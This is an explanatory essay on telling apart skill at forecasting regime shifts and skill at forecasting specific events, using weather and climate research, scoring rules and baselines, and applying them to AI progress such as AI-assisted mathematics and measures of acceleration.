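# Forecasting Regime Shifts and Forecasting Specific Events in AI: How to Tell the Two Skills Apart

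## Regimes, events, lead time and skill

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) may concern the general state of a field or a specific event in it. "AI systems will become able to do research mathematics" is a forecast about the state of a field, while "AI will help prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026" is a forecast about an event, with a specific problem and year. The two kinds of forecast require different knowledge, and a person may be good at one and poor at the other. No single paper introduced the distinction; meteorologists, ecologists and the researchers who run forecasting tournaments each worked out parts of it, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

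In June 2023, language models could imitate an expert's answer but often produced nonsense. Terence Tao, a mathematician and Fields Medalist, nevertheless expected in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023) that "2026-level AI", combined with tools such as formal proof verifiers (programs that check every step of an argument), would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". In Live Science's 2025 article *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years and perhaps settle a few high-profile ones, but he did not say which.

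Much of that has happened. In three years, leading models went from struggling with arithmetic to solving open problems on their own, as Understanding AI reported in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. AI-assisted work has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. Thirty-five days earlier, Tao had guessed "maybe 2050" for that problem, as the blogger thezvi recounted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

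One person's hit and miss don't establish a general rule, especially when the pair attracts notice because the contrast is so sharp. The hit is also debatable, because "trustworthy co-author" is open to interpretation. A fair number of the mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI in July 2026 had found AI helpful in their own research, though in limited ways. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Tao himself complained that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof. Matt Schwartz did get the date right. In December 2024 he bet at even odds that a proof would exist by the end of 2026, and he won $200. Finding out whether the two kinds of foresight are separate skills in general requires many forecasts and precisely defined terms.

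### Regimes, shifts and trends

A regime is a lasting state of a system in which its typical behaviour, growth rate or main causes stay roughly the same. Conditions can still vary within a regime. A rainy season includes dry days, and a period in which AI regularly proves new theorems may include a month with few proofs. A regime shift is the move from one regime to another. A specific event is a single dated occurrence with stated details, such as the proof of a given conjecture by a given year.

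Ecologists have done the most to define a shift. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, defines a *regime shift* as a substantial reorganisation of a system's structure, functions and feedbacks that is often abrupt and persists over time. Feedbacks are the loops that keep a system as it is. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #2 Regime shifts* (2016), a shift happens when one set of dominant feedbacks replaces another. A large shock, such as a hurricane, can cause this, but more often a gradual change, such as habitat loss, weakens the old feedbacks until the system reaches a threshold. AI research has no agreed list of feedbacks to check, so forecasters have to rely on looser signs: changes in what typically happens, how fast it grows and what drives it.

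A regime shift must persist, which distinguishes it from a burst. Alpöge's proof alone is an event. The flow of results around it is better evidence of a new regime in mathematics. Those results include 706 that OpenAI released at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The ability to do this work will not go away, but a few months are too short to tell whether problems will keep being solved at that autumn's pace.

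A shift also differs from a trend that continues, even a steep one. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives an example from Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster (a person with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States at the end of 2024, and Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. His forecasts match a doubling every year, so he predicted a 64-fold rise with no change of regime in the growth rate. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which requires the share to triple every year and is therefore a forecast of a shift relative to Mayland's reading of the current pace.

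Whether a change counts as a regime shift depends on the quantity being measured. If driverless cars reach a sixth of all trips by steady doubling, people who drive for a living may well be in a new regime even though the adoption trend never changed. Ecologists describe this as gradual change with a threshold. The same may have happened in mathematics, where models improved year by year and the number of solved problems jumped once they could complete a long argument without a fatal error. Anyone who claims to have foreseen a regime shift should therefore name the quantity that shifted and show that the forecast did better than extending the existing trend. Doing better than a forecast of no change is too easy in a field that grows every year.

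### Regimes that return and regimes that come once

Meteorologists often use "regime" for a weather pattern that recurs, such as wet and dry seasons or settled and stormy spells. Someone who forecasts before every winter whether it will be wetter than normal has thirty results after thirty years. Past records also show how often each regime occurs, which provides an obvious baseline for judging the forecasts.

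AI becoming able to do research mathematics is a one-way structural change that happens only once. A forecaster who foresaw it has one success, which could reflect insight, luck or a habit of predicting upheaval every year. Ecology lies between these two situations. A collapsed reef may never recover, but researchers can compare it with many other reefs.

Something similar is possible with AI on a small scale, if we treat each field that machines enter as a separate case. Chess came first, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and Go followed about a decade ago, when a machine beat Lee Sedol. Live Science notes that contests between people and machines in such games have since become pointless. Mathematics is a third case, and a historian could find more. But these cases are not independent, because growth in computing power helped in all of them. A forecaster who was right about computing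 would therefore be right about several fields for the same reason, and would deserve less credit than the number of correct forecasts suggests.

### Lead time and baselines

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the date it is about. Tao's 2023 expectation had a lead time of about three years. His remark about 2050 had a lead time of about 24 years, even though the proof arrived within five weeks. Forecasts given as dates are hard to compare with forecasts given as probabilities. The cleanest remedy is to ask every forecaster for the probability that the event will happen within the same window.

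Accuracy usually falls as lead time grows, but faster for some subjects than for others. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues call it far-fetched that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years in advance. They think it less far-fetched to foresee changes in national borders or in the list of nuclear powers, which change slowly and have known antecedents. They also warn against questions so easy that everyone appears skilled, such as whether Pakistan or Iceland was more likely to build a nuclear bomb.

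A baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat, guards against that danger. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, lists the usual ones: random chance, persistence ("tomorrow will be like today") and climatology, the long-run frequency of the thing in question. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right, but it shows little skill because the baseline will nearly always be right too.

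Forecasters need to adjust the base rate of a rare event for the length of the forecast window. If an event has probability f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. People's intuitive estimates tend to be wrong because they either add the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%.

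### The Brier score, the skill score and calibration

Forecasters commonly score probabilities with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed in 2026 gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would fall by the end of the year, as Understanding AI reported. The Riemann proof makes x equal to 1, so their score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Without a proof it would have been (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (An older version of the formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", and its results are twice as large.)

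Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f equals p, so stating p minimizes the expected score. A single score is still weak evidence of skill. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and a forecaster who rightly said 10% then scores 0.81. The average over many forecasts is a better measure.

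Skill is how much more accurate a forecast is than its baseline. The skill score is 1 − (forecast score / baseline score). It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the baseline, and negative for a worse one. JWGFVR gives the example of an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecasters said "rain" on 120 days and were right on 82 of them. They said "no rain" on 245 days and were right on 222. They were therefore right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%, which is less impressive than it sounds because forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

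If "rain" counts as a probability of 1 and "no rain" as 0, the 61 wrong days give an average Brier score of 61/365, or 0.167. It rained on 105 days, about 29% of the year, and a baseline that repeats 29% every morning scores 0.205. The skill score is therefore 1 − (0.167 / 0.205), or roughly 0.18. Against a baseline of "never rain", which scores 0.288, the same forecasts have a skill score of 0.42. A skill score can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline, and forecasters who choose their own can look more skilful by picking a weak one. The 29% baseline is slightly unfair to the forecasters, since nobody knows a year's frequency of rain until the year is over. A real test would use the frequency from earlier years.

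Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Meteorologists call this reliability. Forecasts can be well calibrated without any skill. The baseline that repeats 29% every morning is perfectly calibrated over that year, but it doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can check whether a single 70% forecast of a one-time change was well calibrated.

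### Two questions for any record

A forecaster's record can show whether the forecaster foresaw the new phase and, separately, whether they foresaw which problems, products or dates it would contain. An overall accuracy figure mixes these two results, and a small calculation shows how badly.

JWGFVR warn that pooling unlike cases can mask differences in performance between them and inflate the apparent skill. For example, if it rains on nine days in ten in one town and one day in ten in another, a forecaster who knows only these frequencies will say 90% every day in the first town and 10% every day in the second. Across both towns it rains half the time, so a baseline forecast of 50% for the whole collection scores 0.25. The forecaster's average score is 0.09, for a skill score of 1 − (0.09 / 0.25) = 0.64. Within either town, however, the skill is zero, because the forecaster only repeats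 that town's usual frequency.

The same thing can happen with periods instead of towns. A forecaster who foresees that a quiet decade will give way to a busy one, but has no idea what will happen in any given month of the busy decade, can also earn 0.64. Foreseeing a change of period is a real achievement, unlike knowing which town you are in, which anyone can find out. But it answers only the first question, so the 0.64 is not a reason to trust the forecaster's named events and dates. Statisticians can split such a score into parts.

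A single figure can also make a useful forecast look poor. JWGFVR describe a weather model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region. The storms occur, but not where the model predicted. The forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very valuable to someone issuing a public forecast for the region. Tao's expectation that AI would settle a few high-profile conjectures is like that regional forecast. A scorer who accepts only the right conjecture in the right year would give him no credit for it.

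A correct event forecast doesn't settle the first question either. Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted about 900 pages of a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI, but the proof is unfinished. If he had finished first, a bet on "a proof by the end of 2026" would still have paid out, even though the winner would have foreseen nothing about AI.

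## Why a regime can be predictable when its events are not

A forecaster might foresee a regime and still miss its events for at least three reasons. Errors about single events can cancel out in a total. A slow driver, meaning a gradually changing cause that people can measure in advance, can keep shaping typical outcomes long after the details of the starting situation stop mattering. And many sequences of events can lead to the same broad state. Most of the evidence comes from weather and climate, where forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right.

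### Averaging cancels independent noise

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's rainfall in 25 towns and is typically wrong by 5 millimetres in each. If the errors are independent, the forecasts that are too high and too low will partly cancel out. The forecast of the average rainfall will then typically be wrong by only 5/√25, or 1 millimetre, even though the forecast for each town is still typically wrong by 5 millimetres.

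Real forecasts gain less than this, because their errors are not independent. *Systematic assessment of the effects of space averaging and time averaging* (Li and Stechmann, 2022) measured the gain in global weather forecasts, keeping the lead time at three days and changing only the period or the area over which rain was averaged. For one day's rain in a circle 100 km across, the correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.5. Averaging over six days raised it to only about 0.6. Widening the circle to 1,350 km instead raised it to about 0.8.

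Averaging a rain forecast over a wider circle helps more than averaging it over two days, because rain that falls 200 km from the predicted place may still fall inside the circle. Averaging over two days helps less, probably because a front forecast too far north on Monday will probably be forecast too far north on Tuesday as well, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

Li and Stechmann also calculated how time averaging affects a simple random series in which each value stays close to the last but drifts back towards the mean. The series has a decorrelation time T_d, which is roughly how long a value remains useful for predicting later ones. Averaging over a window of length T_w increases the decorrelation time only to about T_d + T_w/3. For example, two-day averaging raises a decorrelation time of 3.8 days, similar to that of surface temperature, to about 4.5 days. The averaged curve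 looks much smoother but is hardly easier to predict. Likewise, a smooth yearly count of AI breakthroughs would be poor evidence that anyone could have forecast the count.

### Slow drivers outlast the memory of starting conditions

Averaging helps much more when the noise hides a lasting signal. In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) explained why the state of the atmosphere alone does not last long enough to provide one. Two nearly identical states grow apart, and in the simulations of his time a small difference between them doubled every two to four days. If the initial error is 1% of the normal variation in the weather, about seven doublings make the forecast useless, which takes three weeks at three days per doubling. Halving the initial error adds only three days. Better instruments can't extend the forecast indefinitely, because errors in motions too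 small to observe spread to larger ones within about a day. Lorenz concluded that there is an absolute limit of a few weeks on forecasting day-to-day weather.

The ocean changes more slowly than the atmosphere, and Lorenz described how a forecaster could use this. The forecaster measures the present pattern of sea-surface temperature and predicts how long it will last. They then average the weather that usually accompanies such a pattern, and forecast that average instead of the average of all years. The method can beat climatology for as long as the ocean pattern is predictable, even though the forecaster cannot tell which days will be stormy.

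The comparison is hard to carry out, however, because weather varies a great deal under any one ocean pattern and the averages for two patterns may differ only slightly. A small sample can easily show a false difference or hide a real one. Lorenz doubted that enough observations were available in 1975.

Averaging can extend how far ahead a system is predictable when a slowly changing influence drives it. *Impact of tropical teleconnections on the long-range predictability of the atmosphere* (2023) uses a simplified simulation of the atmosphere and the tropical ocean. Forecasts of the simulated atmosphere at a given instant had no skill beyond 40 days, but forecasts of its 67-day average kept a correlation of about 0.2 with the outcome for almost 1,000 days. That correlation is weak, accounting for only 4% of the variation, and the real atmosphere is far more complex than the simulation. Still,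 the result explains why averaging did so little for Li and Stechmann's random series, which contained no slow signal to uncover.

For AI, the usual candidate for a slow driver is the computing power that companies use for training.

### Many paths lead to the same broad state

In some systems, which Lorenz called transitive, the starting state affects the order of events but not their long-run frequencies. A forecaster can therefore predict those frequencies without knowing the starting state.

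The probability of a single event can also be predictable when the event itself is not. *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* (2021) examines a simple model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. From some starting states, chaos makes it impossible to say whether an El Niño will occur, yet the probability of one is nearly the same for all neighbouring states. Someone who measures the starting state imperfectly can still give the right probability.

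In research, the equivalent is a goal that people can reach by several routes. Suppose ten groups try different approaches to a problem, each with an independent 20% chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, but a forecaster who names one group in advance has only a 20% chance of being right. Tao's expectation that AI would settle a few high-profile conjectures was likewise more likely to be right than a forecast naming particular ones, because many different conjectures could count.

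The advantage depends on the routes being separate. If all ten groups need the same untested tool, and the tool has a 20% chance of working, the chance of any success is at most 20%. A forecaster who treats the groups as ten separate routes will be badly overconfident about the regime.

### Lorenz's two kinds of predictability

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. Predictions of the first kind concern how the climate will change over time from its present state. Predictions of the second kind concern how the climate would differ under different outside conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. *On the accuracy with which the lower boundary conditions can be determined* (2009) quotes the climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann, who described the first kind as depending on the initial conditions while the outside conditions stay fixed, and the second as concerning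 the response when the outside conditions change.

Lorenz did not reserve the first kind for specific events and the second for regimes. Whether next winter will be colder than normal is a question about a general state, but he counted it as the first kind because it concerns a particular winter. Such a forecast may get its skill from the ocean, whose present temperature is also a starting condition. The starting state of a slow part of the system can therefore remain useful long after that of a fast part has stopped being useful.

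A prediction based on outside conditions has no date. A climate model's estimate of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, for example, is a conditional forecast because it assumes that the doubling happens. To turn it into a forecast for 2080, we must also forecast how much carbon dioxide people will have emitted by then. Hasselmann therefore regarded human-caused climate change as a mixture of both kinds.

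A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability combines a view of what AI systems could do with given resources and a view of when those resources will arrive. A forecaster who gets the first right and the second wrong would describe the new phase well but misdate it. Lorenz noted that even a system completely controlled by outside forces becomes unpredictable at long range if nobody can predict those forces.

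He also concluded, expecting to surprise his readers, that the easier it is to predict the climate forward from its present state, the harder it is to find out how the climate responds to outside conditions. Slow variations make next year predictable, but they also make any short stretch of years unrepresentative. A researcher who compares ten simulated years with extra carbon dioxide to ten without it may only be seeing a slow swing that would have happened anyway, so the simulation has to run longer than the slow swings last. People who study AI face the same difficulty when they try to attribute a few years of fast progress to one cause, because investment, talent and attention may all have been unusually high in those years.

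### What weather and climate forecasts show

If forecast skill comes first from starting conditions and later from slow drivers, it should fall quickly and then slowly. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, found this pattern in GEM-2, a machine-learning weather model. For each starting date between October 2020 and June 2025, they produced 200 possible futures up to 126 days ahead. They scored these against climatology with a measure that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature. Skill fell quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and slowly after that. They attribute the fast decline to storms and fronts, and the slow decline to sea temperature, soil moisture, snow and other conditions that take weeks or months to change.

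The model beat climatology for about 30 to 40 days on daily rain and wind. For seven-day averages, it did so for about 40 to 50 days on rain and 50 to 60 days on wind, and it kept some skill on temperature near the ground almost to the end of the 126 days. The averaged forecasts beat climatology for longer even though each covered the week after the stated lead time, and so extended further ahead than the daily ones. Rauba and colleagues call these horizons indicative because they did not tune the climatology baseline and a better one would shorten them.

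Single storms and floods had much shorter horizons. GEM-2 began to locate Hurricane Beryl's 2024 landfall in Texas five to six days ahead, Hurricane Melissa's path in 2025 seven to eight days ahead, and the European floods of July 2021 four to five days ahead. These are selected cases, not an average, but they fall well within the period of fast decline.

Forecasting skill that comes from slow conditions, such as those in the ocean, also requires a model that can use them. In the same test, a conventional forecasting system from the US weather agency NOAA lost its skill on surface weather after one or two weeks and was often worse than climatology after that, even though the ocean was just as informative for both systems.

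The longest lead times come from forecasts of El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. In *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase*, Groom, Bassetti and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the tropical Pacific would be in an El Niño, La Niña or neutral phase. The phase depends on whether the three-month average sea temperature in one region is more than 0.5 °C above or below normal. To backtest their method, they trained models for every month from January 2012 to December 2022, using only data from 1981 up to that month, and forecast the phase 1 to 24 months ahead.

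Their forecasts scored better than climatology up to 22 months ahead, and on another measure they had skill at the full 24 months. Given one period that turned out to be El Niño and one that did not, the method had assigned the El Niño period the higher probability 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was also 72% for La Niña and 66% for neutral conditions. The method predicted the El Niños of 2015–16 and 2018–19 two years ahead, along with three La Niñas. It predicted the La Niñas of 2021–22 and 2022–23 only 12 and 8 months ahead, and at lead times over six months it predicted an El Niño for 2019–20 that did not happen, although the ocean came close to the threshold.

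The two-year result is less secure than the one-year result. Eleven years contain only a handful of El Niños and La Niñas, and on the main skill score the advantage over climatology was statistically significant only up to nine months. Groom and colleagues also used outcomes from the whole test period to train a model that estimated which of their 158,400 individual models were likely to be right. The weights in a forecast dated 2015 could therefore depend on results from 2020, which a forecaster in 2015 would not have had.

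North American weather regimes show that a broad target does not guarantee skill. These regimes are large, recurring pressure patterns that last for days or weeks, and each brings typical temperatures and rainfall to different parts of the continent. Pérez-Carrasquilla and Molina (2024), in *An Earth-System-Oriented View of the S2S Predictability of North American Weather Regimes*, trained models to predict which of four regimes would dominate a week, or whether none would, one to eight weeks ahead. Using data from 1981 to 2020, they tested the models on each decade after training on the other three. They compared the results with forecasts that the current regime would persist and with guesses based on the usual frequencies.

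Models that used only the state of the atmosphere did best in the first two weeks. Models that used only the ocean had nearly the same skill at every lead time and beat the baselines after week two, as expected of a slow driver. In summer, the models had virtually no skill at predicting which regime would occur. Their summer skill came from correctly predicting weeks with no dominant regime, which make up 44% of summer weeks and 18% of winter weeks. Over the year as a whole, the models predicted one of the four patterns, the Alaskan Ridge, no better than the baselines did. Pérez-Carrasquilla and Molina were looking for the sources of skill rather than building a working forecast system, so they calculated normal conditions from all forty years, including the test years.

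Lead time may matter less than the conditions in which people forecast. Bashir, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Dual-Scale Temporal Fusion Reveals Structured Predictability in Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Temperature Prediction*, forecast temperatures in the mainland United States 30 to 90 days ahead. Their typical error was about 5.8 °C in winter and 2.7 °C in summer, a larger difference than between lead times of 30 and 90 days. Winter temperatures vary more, so a climatology forecast also has larger errors in winter, and the gap in skill may be smaller than the gap in error. Still, a forecaster's record from a calm period may not show how well they will do in a turbulent one.

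### A toy model of shared and task-specific error

A small model shows how these mechanisms could work for AI. Suppose a forecaster expects AI capability to grow by 1 unit a year, but the true rate typically differs from this by 20%. Each task requires a certain level of capability, and the forecaster's estimate of that level is typically off by 2 units. The error in the growth rate is the same for every task, while the errors in the required levels are independent from task to task.

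For a task that the forecaster expects AI to manage in L years, the error in the rate shifts the date by about 0.2 × L years, and the error in difficulty shifts it by about 2 years. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical timing error for one task is √((0.2L)² + 2²). The typical error for the average date of n such tasks is √((0.2L)² + 2²/n), because averaging reduces only the errors in difficulty.

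| Lead time | Error for the average of 25 tasks | Error for one task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 4.0 years | 4.5 years | 1.1 |

Five years ahead, the forecaster dates the general advance about twice as accurately as a single task. If the errors follow a bell curve, the forecast for the average has about a 65% chance of being within a year of the truth, compared with about 35% for a single task. Ten years ahead, the chances are about 38% and 28%.

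The advantage shrinks because the shared error grows with lead time and never averages out across tasks. With a million tasks instead of 25, the error at ten years would still be 2.0 years. A forecaster who has misjudged the pace of the whole field will date nearly every task too early or too late, and adding more tasks will make the forecast look more precise without correcting that mistake. The regime forecast also gets worse in absolute terms, and at ten years it is nearly as inaccurate as the forecast for a single task at five.

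How fast the advantage shrinks depends on two assumptions. The first is that the forecaster judges the difficulty of distant tasks as accurately as that of near ones, which is generous. If the error in difficulty were instead 40% of the distance to the task, it would still be 2 units at five years but 4 units at ten, and the ratio would stay at 2.1. The second is that the forecaster's estimate of the growth rate is wrong by the same amount every year. If each year's growth instead varied independently by 20%, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the ratio at ten years would be about 2.8. The regime's advantage at long lead times therefore depends heavily on whether forecasters consistently misjudge the pace of progress or only fail to predict its yearly variation.

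### When events are easier to forecast than regimes

A regime shift can be harder to date than a single event when the shift depends on a threshold that nobody can see. Suppose that all 25 tasks also require some new ability, and that the forecaster's estimate of when it will appear is typically off by a further 3 years. At a five-year lead, the error for the average of the 25 tasks rises from 1.1 to 3.2 years, while the error for a separate task that existing methods can solve is still 2.2 years.

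Climate may have thresholds of this kind. Lorenz described systems he called almost intransitive, which keep one set of typical conditions for a long time and then switch to another without any obvious slow cause. He reported a conjecture that the climate switches between ice ages and warm periods in this way. A forecast that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now is almost certainly right, and will be more accurate than a baseline that averages over ice ages and warm periods. But that forecast only assumes that the present regime will continue, so it contains no information about when the regime will end.

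Knowing more about the slow driver may not help near a threshold. *Rough basin boundaries in high dimension* (2020) analyses systems with two stable states, in which a slow part interacts with a fast, chaotic one. Even if the slow part is perfectly predictable on its own, the fast part can make it impossible to predict which state the combined system will end up in. The simple El Niño model in *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* also has starting states from which even the probability of an El Niño is hard to predict, because a tiny change in the starting state greatly changes that probability.

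Shocks can also make the timing of a regime shift hard to predict. If a hurricane pushes a weakened reef into a new regime, the date of the shift is no more predictable than the hurricane, and forecasters can predict where a hurricane will be only about a week ahead. They may know years in advance that the reef is vulnerable, but not when the shift will come.

Other events are easy to predict because they follow a schedule. Lorenz pointed out that simple extrapolation predicts the daily and yearly cycles in the weather very well. Similarly, a forecaster can usually get the date of an election or the start of a conference right without understanding the regime around it. Such questions, like dry-season forecasts for the Sahara, can inflate a forecaster's record.

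Even in chaotic systems, some individual events are much easier to forecast than others. In *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) studied 211 extreme bursts in a simulated turbulent fluid. They measured how far ahead a machine-learning model could predict each burst more accurately than the long-run average would. They expressed this in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Most bursts became unpredictable beyond one or two Lyapunov times, but a few were predictable more than four ahead. Removing fine detail from the starting state made little difference until the researchers also removed structures about a quarter to a third as wide as the simulated area. The bursts that were predictable furthest ahead tended to come from groups of vortices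 that held together for longer.

Like a regime, an event can therefore be predictable if something large and long-lasting produces it. To judge how far ahead an event can be foreseen, a forecaster should ask what would cause it and how long that cause has been in place, since the event's size or fame is a poor guide.

### Where the comparison between weather and AI fails

There is much less evidence for a reliable slow driver in AI than in the ocean. Groom and colleagues had 520 months of data covering several El Niños and La Niñas and still describe this as a small-data problem, whereas AI has moved into research mathematics only once.

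Relationships measured in one regime may also fail in the next. Lorenz warned that all standard weather observations come from a warm period, and that formulas fitted to them might not hold in an ice age. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate training resources to a model's performance, may fail in the same way.

AI tasks are probably less independent than the toy model assumes, because the same few systems attempt most of them and one improved model may solve many at once. If errors in estimating difficulty are correlated across tasks, averaging cancels less of the error, and the regime forecast loses some of its advantage even at short lead times.

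People also respond to forecasts about AI, whereas forecasts of El Niño don't affect the ocean. A widely believed prediction of fast progress may attract investment and speed progress up, or it may lead governments to restrict the work. Either response changes the driver the prediction was based on.

Finally, AI events may be hard to predict for a different reason than storms are. Chaos limits every storm forecaster, however good their instruments, but an AI result may surprise the public only because a company has kept it private. An employee who has seen the unpublished work could easily predict the announcement. AI research has no agreed equivalent of the error-doubling time that Lorenz used to set a limit for weather forecasts, so a poor record of predicting AI events does not prove that the events were unpredictable.

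## How to write regime and event questions that can be checked

A forecasting record shows skill only if someone can later tell which forecasts came true. This is often impossible for old long-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2019), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Its main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them.

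When a forecast can't be checked, the wording is often too vague. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected a central data store "with wide access" to be operating sometime between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that, given the growth of the internet, this forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast, of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, leaves open whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests would count.

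Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked without data. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for checking it, but neither had figures for 2000, so they had to guess. They also read every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a given year, which produced some odd verdicts. Most of the forecasters had given no probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with.

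Forecasters can still make broad forecasts, because a regime question can be as precise as an event question, although it takes more work to write. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 concerns the general state of the atmosphere, and anyone can check it. The forecast about the data store can't be checked, even though it concerns a single kind of facility.

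### Naming the regime and its cause

The question writer starts by naming the regime and its expected cause. For example, the regime might be that the yearly pace of AI capability growth at least doubles and stays that high for two years, and the expected cause might be that AI systems do more of the work of AI research. If the pace doubled because companies bought far more chips, a forecaster who had expected automated research would have been right by luck.

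Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines "dramatic acceleration" by both pace and cause. The pace must double, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In forecasting, separate questions about pace and cause are cleaner, because a dispute about the cause then can't delay resolving the question about pace.

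"Double" also needs a definition. Anthropic means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. An earlier version of the policy spoke of compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the wording in April.

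METR (2025), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a similar question about a tripled pace. They asked how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute expresses all progress as if it came from computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the power needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. But no instrument measures this across very different models, so METR's definition relies on an imagined panel of experts who compare the models' economic value.

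### Choosing indicators before anyone knows the outcome

Since no single measure captures AI capability, the writer needs several. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group looked for a change of pace in four of them:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
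- an index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

All four metrics except the WeirdML index showed strong evidence of acceleration. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing these results can conclude that AI progress sped up, by requiring three of the four metrics to show acceleration, or that it didn't, by requiring all four.

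Requiring at least three of four indicators to double, rather than any one, reduces the risk of mistaking random variation for a regime shift. Suppose each indicator independently has a 20% chance of appearing to double through random variation. At least one will then appear to double 59% of the time, but at least three will do so only about 3% of the time. Someone who looks for a suitable indicator after the fact is in effect requiring only one. Real indicators move together, so requiring three gives less protection than this calculation suggests.

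It helps to include an indicator that has little in common with the rest. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models intensively. For the regime above, the writer could therefore use the Epoch index, the time horizon, WeirdML V2 and a panel of named judges who compare how well each year's best models do ordinary office work. At least three of the four, including the panel's verdict, would have to show a doubled pace.

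Muehlhauser describes how judges can make almost any imprecise forecast checkable. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would settle any disagreement. The method is often expensive, and the forecaster has to predict how the judges will behave as well as what will happen.

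### Setting thresholds and dates

A question about whether the pace of progress will double should state the rate that would count, because a doubling depends on the starting point. The highest score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. According to Epoch AI, the figure for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. The current pace is already more than double that, so a question about a further doubling should specify 28 points a year.

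To guard against a slow starting point, Anthropic's policy requires the pace to double relative to both the expected pace and the fastest pace sustained for at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

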